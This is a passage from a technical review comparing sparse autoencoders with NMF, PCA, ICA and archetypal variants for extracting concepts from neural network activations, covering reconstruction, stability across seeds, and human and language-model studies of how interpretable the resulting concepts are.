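Ordinary NMF does not work on networks with negative activations, and PCA's codes are not sparse. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) therefore compares SAEs with semi-NMF and with convex NMF, a version of semi-NMF that builds its atoms from non-negative combinations of the data. It tests them on four large vision models (ConvNeXt, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT) at several levels of sparsity.

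At equal sparsity, the SAEs had lower reconstruction error than both NMF variants on all four models. They were also less stable across runs that differed only in random seed. The table shows the results for DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms, of which about 200 were active at a time.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
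| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

This comparison matches the number of atoms, the sparsity and the data. However, Fel and colleagues trained the NMF variants by gradient descent with an L1 penalty instead of the usual alternating updates. A solver designed for NMF might have reconstructed the activations better, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

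They interpret a stability of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts survive a second run and the rest are new. The average alone does not show this, because it would also be 0.5 if every atom had a partner with a similarity of 0.5. In either case, many atoms have no close match. For the class "rabbit", the second most important concept in one run had a similarity of only 0.58 with its nearest counterpart in another. An analyst who trained a single SAE could not tell that this concept depended on the seed.

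### Building atoms from real activations

The archetypal SAE is their remedy. It makes each atom a weighted average of real activations,

D = WA,

where W has no negative entries and each of its rows adds up to 1. The name comes from archetypal analysis, a method that Cutler and Breiman published in 1994.

The earlier patches (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) show how the constraint can help. Ordinary NMF could also rebuild them from the atoms (1.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1.5). The constraint excludes those atoms because a weighted average of the patches must lie on the line between the two patches. With k = 2, the only atoms that rebuild both patches exactly are then the patches themselves. The drawback is that if every activation mixes a concept with others, every average of the activations does too, so no atom can represent that concept by itself.

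W needs a column for every activation, and one pass through ImageNet gives over 250 million patch activations for DINOv2. Fel and colleagues therefore replace A with a matrix C of 32,000 k-means centres. Averages of these centres cannot reach the most extreme activations, so a relaxed version adds a small correction,

D = WC + Λ,

and limits the length of each row of Λ. Training adjusts W and Λ but leaves C fixed. On DINOv2, the relaxed version explained almost as much variance as the TopK SAE and was about as stable as the NMF variants.

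Some of this stability may come from how the dictionary is initialized. In the published code, each atom starts at its own k-means centre. If all runs use the same centres, they begin with identical dictionaries, while ordinary SAEs usually start from random dictionaries. Starting a TopK SAE from the same centres would show how much the constraint itself contributes.

Fel and colleagues also tested the methods on images with known contents. They made 12 sets of collages, each collage combining four objects from a pool of 9 to 20, and gave every method as many atoms as there were objects in the pool. For each object, they found the atom and threshold that best predicted whether that object was in an image. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE averaged 94% accuracy, against 83% for semi-NMF, 81% for ICA and the TopK SAE, 80% for PCA and 77% for k-means.

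The lower scores are less impressive than they look because always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% of the time with 20. The archetypal result is still notable because every collage contained four objects, so the method had no activations from a single object to learn from.

Another test measured the highest cosine similarity between each class's weight vector in a classifier's final layer and any atom. With 32,000 atoms on ConvNeXt, the average across classes was 0.56 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.17 for the TopK SAE. This is weaker evidence, because in a late layer a class's average activation tends to point in the same direction as its weight vector. Atoms built from averages therefore have an advantage whether or not they represent separate concepts.

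### Why important atoms can change with the seed

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that the atoms with the largest effects on a language model can be the least reproducible. It compares TopK SAEs trained with different seeds on ten models, and counts an atom as shared if the other SAE has an atom whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7. Across whole dictionaries, 47% to 66% of atoms were shared. Among the 50 atoms whose removal most damaged the model's predictions, only 4% to 13% were shared in five of the models.

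The paper traces this to a few tokens with extremely large activations, which put 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the models' middle layers along the first principal component. An SAE can rebuild this component in many ways. For example, it can rebuild the direction (1, 0) from one atom pointing that way, or from the atoms (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a coefficient of 5/6, because their second entries cancel. The atoms (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) also work, each with a coefficient of 5/8. Training a TopK SAE doesn't favor the single atom as long as the number of active atoms stays within the limit, so the solution it learns can depend on the random seed.

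The cancellation also explains why these atoms seem so important. Removing one atom from the first pair leaves (0.5, 0.67) or (0.5, −0.67), an error that points partly in a direction absent from the original activation. The resulting damage shows that the SAE's reconstruction depends on both atoms, but it doesn't show that the model uses a concept corresponding to either.

An L1 penalty favours the single atom over the pair because the single atom needs a coefficient of only 1, while the pair's coefficients add up to 1.67. Adding this penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the shared proportion of the top 50 from 6% to 95% and changed sparsity and error by less than 1%. In the affected models, removing the first principal component before training and adding it back afterwards also raised the shared proportion, to between 73% and 99.5%.

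Neither result means the whole dictionary becomes stable. With the first component removed, 44 to 68% of all atoms were shared, about the same as before. SAEs trained with a ReLU and an L1 penalty shared more of their atoms, 69 to 85%, which agrees with the greater stability of the L1 version on DINOv2. The choice of sparsity rule can therefore affect stability even when it makes little difference to reconstruction.

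Groups of atoms may be more stable than single ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which many individual atoms did not recur, but the subspaces they spanned largely did. The recurring atoms carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. PCA can behave similarly when its directions rotate within a stable plane. An analyst could then trust the subspace but should be cautious about naming each axis.

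### More data helps reconstruction first

The amount of training data also affects which atoms an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and with 25 million it was generally very close.

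The atoms took much longer to settle. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of atoms had a close one-to-one match in the full version at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. So a researcher who stopped collecting data once the error levelled off would have a dictionary whose atoms would still change with more data.

More data may not be enough, however. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on a random fraction of the data and on all of it approach the same atoms as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that the training objective has a single best dictionary, apart from the order of the atoms, and that training finds it. The competing pairs of atoms for the first principal component show how an objective can have more than one best dictionary.

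Randomly sampled activations preserved reconstruction better than activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible. But the more diverse activations gave atoms that a language model could describe better in 79% of matched comparisons.

### PCA with as many active coefficients as an SAE

Standard PCA with k atoms uses the same k directions for every input, whereas an SAE selects a few atoms from a large dictionary for each input. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests two versions of PCA to separate the effect of this selection from the effect of the learned atoms. Fixed PCA uses the same 64 components for every token. Adaptive PCA computes all the components and keeps the 64 largest coefficients for each token.

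The scores count only variance outside the first principal component, because that component can hide large errors. An SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the first component. The last column below shows the share of the gap between fixed PCA and the SAE that adaptive PCA closed.

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | TopK SAE | Gap closed |
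|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 57% |
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 45% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 24% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 23% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the components for each token lowered the unexplained variance from 0.69 to 0.59, while the SAE reached 0.25. Most of the SAE's advantage on this model came from its larger, learned dictionary. On Pythia-70M, whose activations have only 512 dimensions, per-token selection accounted for more than half of the gap.

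Qwen is an exception among the wider models, partly because its SAE uses many of its 64 coefficients to represent the first principal component, while PCA gets 64 coefficients in addition to that component. When the SAE was also given 64 coefficients beyond that component, its unexplained variance fell to 0.21, and adaptive PCA closed only 32% of the gap.

This comparison roughly matches the number of active coefficients, but not the number of atoms or the amount of training data. On Llama, fixed PCA has 64 directions, while adaptive PCA can choose from 4,096 and the SAE from 16,384. Just recording which 64 of the SAE's atoms are active takes about 600 bits per token, and fixed PCA does not need this information. PCA learned from one million activations and the SAE from five million. The test activations came from the SAE's training data, but this probably made little difference, because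 the SAE's unexplained variance on new text was almost the same, at 0.26.

### The same test on satellite data

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) reports a similar comparison that also includes ICA and NMF. It uses AlphaEarth and Tessera, two networks that summarize a year of satellite observations. For each pixel, a 10-metre square of land, AlphaEarth produces 64 numbers and Tessera produces 128. Each method in the table uses about 16 coefficients per pixel.

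| Method | Variance explained, AlphaEarth | Variance explained, Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| NMF, 16 atoms | 68.4% | 50.3% |
| PCA, 16 atoms | 69.6% | 51.9% |
| ICA, 16 atoms | 69.6% | 51.9% |
| SAE with fixed random atoms | 77.5% | 53.4% |
| PCA, best 16 per pixel | 88% | 72% |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 93.4% | 82.8% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 97.3% | 91.9% |

ICA scores the same as PCA because it only changes the axes within PCA's subspace. NMF is slightly worse. The data contain negative numbers, which NMF can't take, so Benson and colleagues first subtracted the minimum of each dimension. They then coded new pixels by ordinary least squares, which allows negative coefficients, so the test measures how well NMF's atoms span the data rather than how well a purely additive code works.

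Choosing the 16 best principal components for each pixel closed 67% of the gap between fixed PCA and the BatchTopK SAE on AlphaEarth, and 50% on Tessera. These shares are larger than for most of the language models, probably because the coefficients are a larger fraction of the dimensions. Sixteen coefficients are a quarter of AlphaEarth's dimensions and an eighth of Tessera's, while 64 coefficients are less than 2% of Llama's.

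As in the language-model test, the methods share only the number of active coefficients. The SAEs had 1,024 atoms and trained on pixels from 100,000 patches of land, each with 4,096 pixels. PCA, ICA and NMF used one pixel from each patch. With so few dimensions, 100,000 pixels should be enough for PCA, so the difference in data probably explains little of the gap.

The leading SAE atoms were also related to the principal components. In one SAE with 1,024 atoms trained on AlphaEarth, the atom closest to each of five of the six leading components was among the six atoms that contributed most to the SAE's code. The cosine similarities were between 0.51 and 0.79. Benson and colleagues describe these atoms as pieces of the components, each covering one region of the world. An SAE can thus split a global component into several regional atoms without finding an entirely new pattern.

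The random-atom SAE learns which atoms to activate but never changes their directions. It beat fixed PCA on AlphaEarth, so choosing from many atoms can work better there than using 16 optimal directions. On three other sets of satellite embeddings, random atoms did worse than PCA. The trained SAE's advantage over PCA shrank when more coefficients were active. On OlmoEarth, which has 768 dimensions, the SAE explained 65% of the variance and PCA 30% with 16 active coefficients. With 185, the SAE explained 87% and PCA 79%.

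Sparsity alone can also make atoms seem more specific. Benson and colleagues counted how many of 20 labelled groups, such as water and cropland, each atom or dimension could help identify. On AlphaEarth, the median was 12 for an original dimension and 9 for a principal component. In a trained SAE, 88% of atoms helped identify at most one group, but so did 89% of atoms in the random-atom SAE. An atom active on fewer than 2% of pixels can rarely identify a broad group, so most atoms in the trained SAE helped identify none.

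## Whether people can recognize and use the concepts

A dictionary can rebuild activations accurately and stay the same from run to run without making sense to anyone, so researchers have tested concepts on people. Some tasks measure whether participants recognize a concept in a new image, some whether they give it the same name, and some whether it helps them predict what the network will do. A concept that does well on one task can do badly on another.

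### Matching a region to its concept

Zhang and colleagues compared NMF, k-means and PCA in a study of 157 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They divided the participants into nine groups, one for each combination of method and classifier. In each trial, participants saw an image with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by five example images. They had to choose the concept that matched the region, and a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

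| Classifier | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA on all three classifiers (p < 0.001) but beat clustering significantly only on Inception-V3 (p = 0.019). Zhang and colleagues conclude that clustering also beats PCA, which holds for the two ResNet50 classifiers but not for Inception-V3 (p = 0.754). With about 17 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of eight points between NMF and clustering. The clustering groups saw k-means clusters of grid positions, so their scores do not measure how well people recognize ACE's image segments.

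Zhang and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20%, which raises the weakest results. Someone who guessed on all 15 test images would have a 40% chance of being excluded. The remaining guessers would average about 27%, so PCA's score of 37.8% is closer to guessing than it appears.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that PCA did badly because its axes start from the mean activation and can point towards negative values, which have no clear meaning after a ReLU. The display may also have contributed, because participants saw only images with high coefficients, which show one end of each principal component. If a component contrasts two patterns, people need to see both ends to understand it.

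The study also used favourable examples. Each class had a dictionary of ten atoms, but participants saw only the five with the highest weights. The test images came from the 10% that most strongly activated the concept, to ensure the concept was present. The scores measure how well people recognize clear examples of important concepts within one class. Recognition could be much worse for images with middling coefficients, or for a general dictionary with thousands of atoms.

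### Concepts as subspaces

In 2025, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues used a similar task in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* to improve on multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), which represents each concept as a small subspace instead of a single direction. MCD clusters activation vectors that lie near the same subspace, then uses PCA to find a few directions for each cluster. Another subspace holds whatever the concepts leave out. If only a linear layer follows, the contributions of all the subspaces add up to the class score.

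MCD highlights blocky regions because it works with positions on the feature map. The new version, HU-MCD, uses the Segment Anything Model to divide each image into objects and parts. It then passes each segment through the classifier with a mask that discards activations from the rest of the image, so it does not need ACE's filler colour.

The study had 41 participants, who each saw five images per method from a pool of ten ImageNet classes. For each image, they could choose up to three of five concepts, or none. They also marked which concepts they recognized and described those in one or two words.

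| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts marked as recognizable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognizable, with a description no other concept shared | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

People recognized half of MCD's concepts but matched fewer than a third of the regions correctly. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class often look alike, so a person can recognize each one but not tell them apart.

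HU-MCD's lead is large, but the participants did not see concepts from the NMF-based methods ICE and CRAFT, so the study does not show that HU-MCD's concepts are clearer than theirs. The segmentation model also learned from human-drawn masks, so its segments follow boundaries that people notice. Some of the advantage may come from these outlines rather than from better concepts in the classifier's activations. Showing MCD's concepts with the same outlines would separate the two effects.

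Scores from different tasks are not comparable. ACE's concepts scored 43% here but 99% in the odd-one-out test by Ghorbani and colleagues.

### NMF atoms against single neurons

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether NMF atoms are easier to recognize than single neurons. They recruited 481 people for three experiments, and 392 passed the checks for attention and understanding. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or atom and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

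For each of 80 neurons per network, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most and used CRAFT to extract ten atoms from the activations of the neuron's layer. They tested the atom that was strongest in the most images. If the neuron responded to a mixture of patterns, this atom should represent one of them.

In the first experiment, on ResNet50, participants chose correctly 83.5% of the time for atoms and 78.8% for neurons. But they could sometimes choose correctly without knowing what the atom or neuron represented. If the weakly activating images showed monkeys, for example, a participant could reject a new picture of a monkey. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore chose weakly activating images from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones. The gap widened, with participants choosing correctly 85.1% of the time for atoms and 76.2%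 for neurons. In the third experiment, on VGG16, the scores were 81.5% for atoms and 77.1% for neurons.

All three differences were statistically significant, and the advantage of atoms grew in deeper layers. But the differences were modest because people already did fairly well with neurons. Colin and colleagues say that their control only partly removed the shortcut. They also selected each atom using one neuron's strongest images, so the experiments do not show how recognizable the atoms of a dictionary for the whole layer would be.

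Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later measured how much the shortcut can inflate scores. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, they repeated the original neuron test but replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little about the neuron. Participants still scored 60.0% on ResNet50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer.

Differences in baseline can reverse a comparison between networks. Earlier research reported 83% for ResNet50 and 80% for the transformer, but ResNet50 scored 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer about 26 points above its own. The comparison of atoms with neurons is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses the same network for both, but atoms and neurons could still have different baselines, which the 2024 study did not measure.

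### Agreement, confidence and location

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to describe each concept in one or two words. They converted the descriptions into word vectors and measured how similar different people's answers were. On the two ImageNet classifiers, average similarity did not differ significantly between NMF, clustering and PCA. On birds, NMF and clustering both scored 0.70, significantly higher than PCA at 0.59.

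Participants' own ratings were even less informative. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, the PCA group matched only 37.8% of the regions correctly but reported 78.3% confidence, about the same as the NMF group's 77.7%. Ratings of understanding, satisfaction, sufficiency and completeness mostly did not differ between methods. The only significant difference between two methods was that participants were more satisfied with clustering than with PCA on birds.

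Colin and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with confidence in SAE atoms. They trained an SAE on each of six vision transformers and collected about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants saw a synthetic image that strongly activated an atom, along with nine photographs and heatmaps. They either clicked where they expected the atom to be active in a new image, or described the atom and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

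The location score depends on how the clicked pixel ranks in the atom's heatmap. Let p be the share of pixels with lower values than the clicked one, and m the share with values below the heatmap's average. The score is

0.5 · p/m if p is below m, and 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

If m is 0.8 and a click ranks above 95% of pixels, the score is 0.875. Clicks spread evenly over the image would average 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.35 in this example, not the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues treat as chance. Guessing therefore scores lower when an atom is active in a small area. The table multiplies the location scores by 100. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions.

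| Network | Location | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People felt most confident about DINOv2's atoms, but they were worst at locating these atoms and agreed least about what the atoms were. Users' confidence would therefore be a misleading basis for choosing a network.

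The same extraction method also produced much clearer concepts on some networks than on others. Atoms active in small, well-defined areas were easier to locate and describe, and the networks with more such atoms scored higher. A network's accuracy at classifying images did not predict its score, but with six networks the study could detect only very strong relationships. The study did not include NMF or PCA, so it does not show whether SAE atoms are clearer than the concepts those methods extract.

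People can also agree on an atom's name and still be unsure when it is active. In a survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, most of the 16 participants correctly identified two SAE atoms as "branches" and "water". They found it harder to predict how active the atoms would be in different parts of new images. Their predictions had average correlations of 0.51 and 0.63 with the true values, while a language model working from captions reached 0.66 and 0.88. The survey covered only two atoms, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

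### Clear concepts that the network may not use

A concept that everyone recognizes may still be unimportant to the network, like the asphalt that ACE found in pictures of police vans, so some of the human studies also checked importance. Colin and colleagues (2024) measured it with gradient times input. The ResNet50 atoms scored about as high as the matching neurons, and the VGG16 atoms scored slightly higher. For the 2026 study, they chose the three atoms that contributed most to the prediction for each of 559 images. These checks make the results more relevant to the network's decisions, but they don't show that a person who understands an atom can use it.

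### Predicting the network's decisions

Fel and colleagues tested this for CRAFT with a benchmark that researchers had originally developed for heatmaps. Participants saw five images with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted its decisions on seven new images without explanations. They did this three times. The utility score is

utility = average accuracy of people trained with explanations / average accuracy of people trained without them.

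A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The benchmark has three tasks: finding a bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves, learning how a classifier recognizes leaves that non-experts find hard to identify, and understanding the errors of a classifier of two fox species.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency heatmap | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
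| SmoothGrad heatmap | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

People trained with CRAFT averaged 94% accuracy on huskies and wolves, compared with 62% for people who saw no explanations. On leaves, people averaged 86.1% with CRAFT and 85.0% with SmoothGrad, a difference of about a quarter of an image per person over the 21 test images. On foxes, where users needed to understand complicated errors, people trained with CRAFT averaged 52%, which was close to guessing and below the 60% for people who saw no explanations. No other method improved on that baseline either.

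Each ACE or CRAFT condition had only 22 to 32 participants. Fel and colleagues report 84 participants in total for huskies and wolves, but their three groups add up to 76. They list new participants only for ACE and CRAFT, so the scores for heatmaps and for no explanation probably come from the earlier benchmark, which had 1,150 participants. Differences between the two sets of participants could explain CRAFT's tiny lead on leaves, but they are unlikely to explain a gain of more than 30 points on huskies and wolves.

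The study does not isolate the benefit of NMF, because CRAFT also differs from ACE in its use of crops, its importance scores and its maps. Adding the maps raised the husky score from 1.38 to 1.53, which suggests that people benefited from seeing where a concept was as well as what it was.

### Language models as substitutes for participants

Because human studies are slow and expensive, *ConSim* replaces the participants with language models. A model reads texts, a classifier's predictions for them, and an explanation based on concepts, then predicts the classifier's output on new texts. NMF, SAEs and ICA did best. The researchers tried between 3 and 500 concepts, and the best number was often very high, partly because the explanation showed only the most important concepts.

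Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, broadly reproduced this ranking with other classifiers and semi-NMF in place of NMF. SAEs, ICA and semi-NMF beat the no-explanation baseline, while PCA and the closely related singular value decomposition (SVD) ranked near the bottom. But when the class names were visible, explanations improved the predictions only slightly.

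The classifier had got half of the test texts wrong, so always giving the correct class would score 50% at predicting its output. A language model that saw only the task and the class names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 70% on several datasets. On those datasets, it must have made the same mistake as the classifier on at least 40% of the texts the classifier got wrong. It could often predict the classifier's output by attempting the task itself.

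Equal averages can hide large differences between explanations. In a test on the classes "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon", SVD and SAE both averaged 71.2%. For "dentist", the SVD explanation listed words about professors and scholarship as evidence against the class, while the SAE explanation listed words about teeth and dentistry as evidence for it.

*ConSim* tried to prevent the shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues found that this creates another shortcut. They tested a made-up explanation that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0", and it outperformed every real method despite containing nothing about how the classifier worked. A concept about surgery could help in the same way, by revealing what the label stands for. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a baseline in every test with hidden names,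 and using more texts that the classifier gets wrong.
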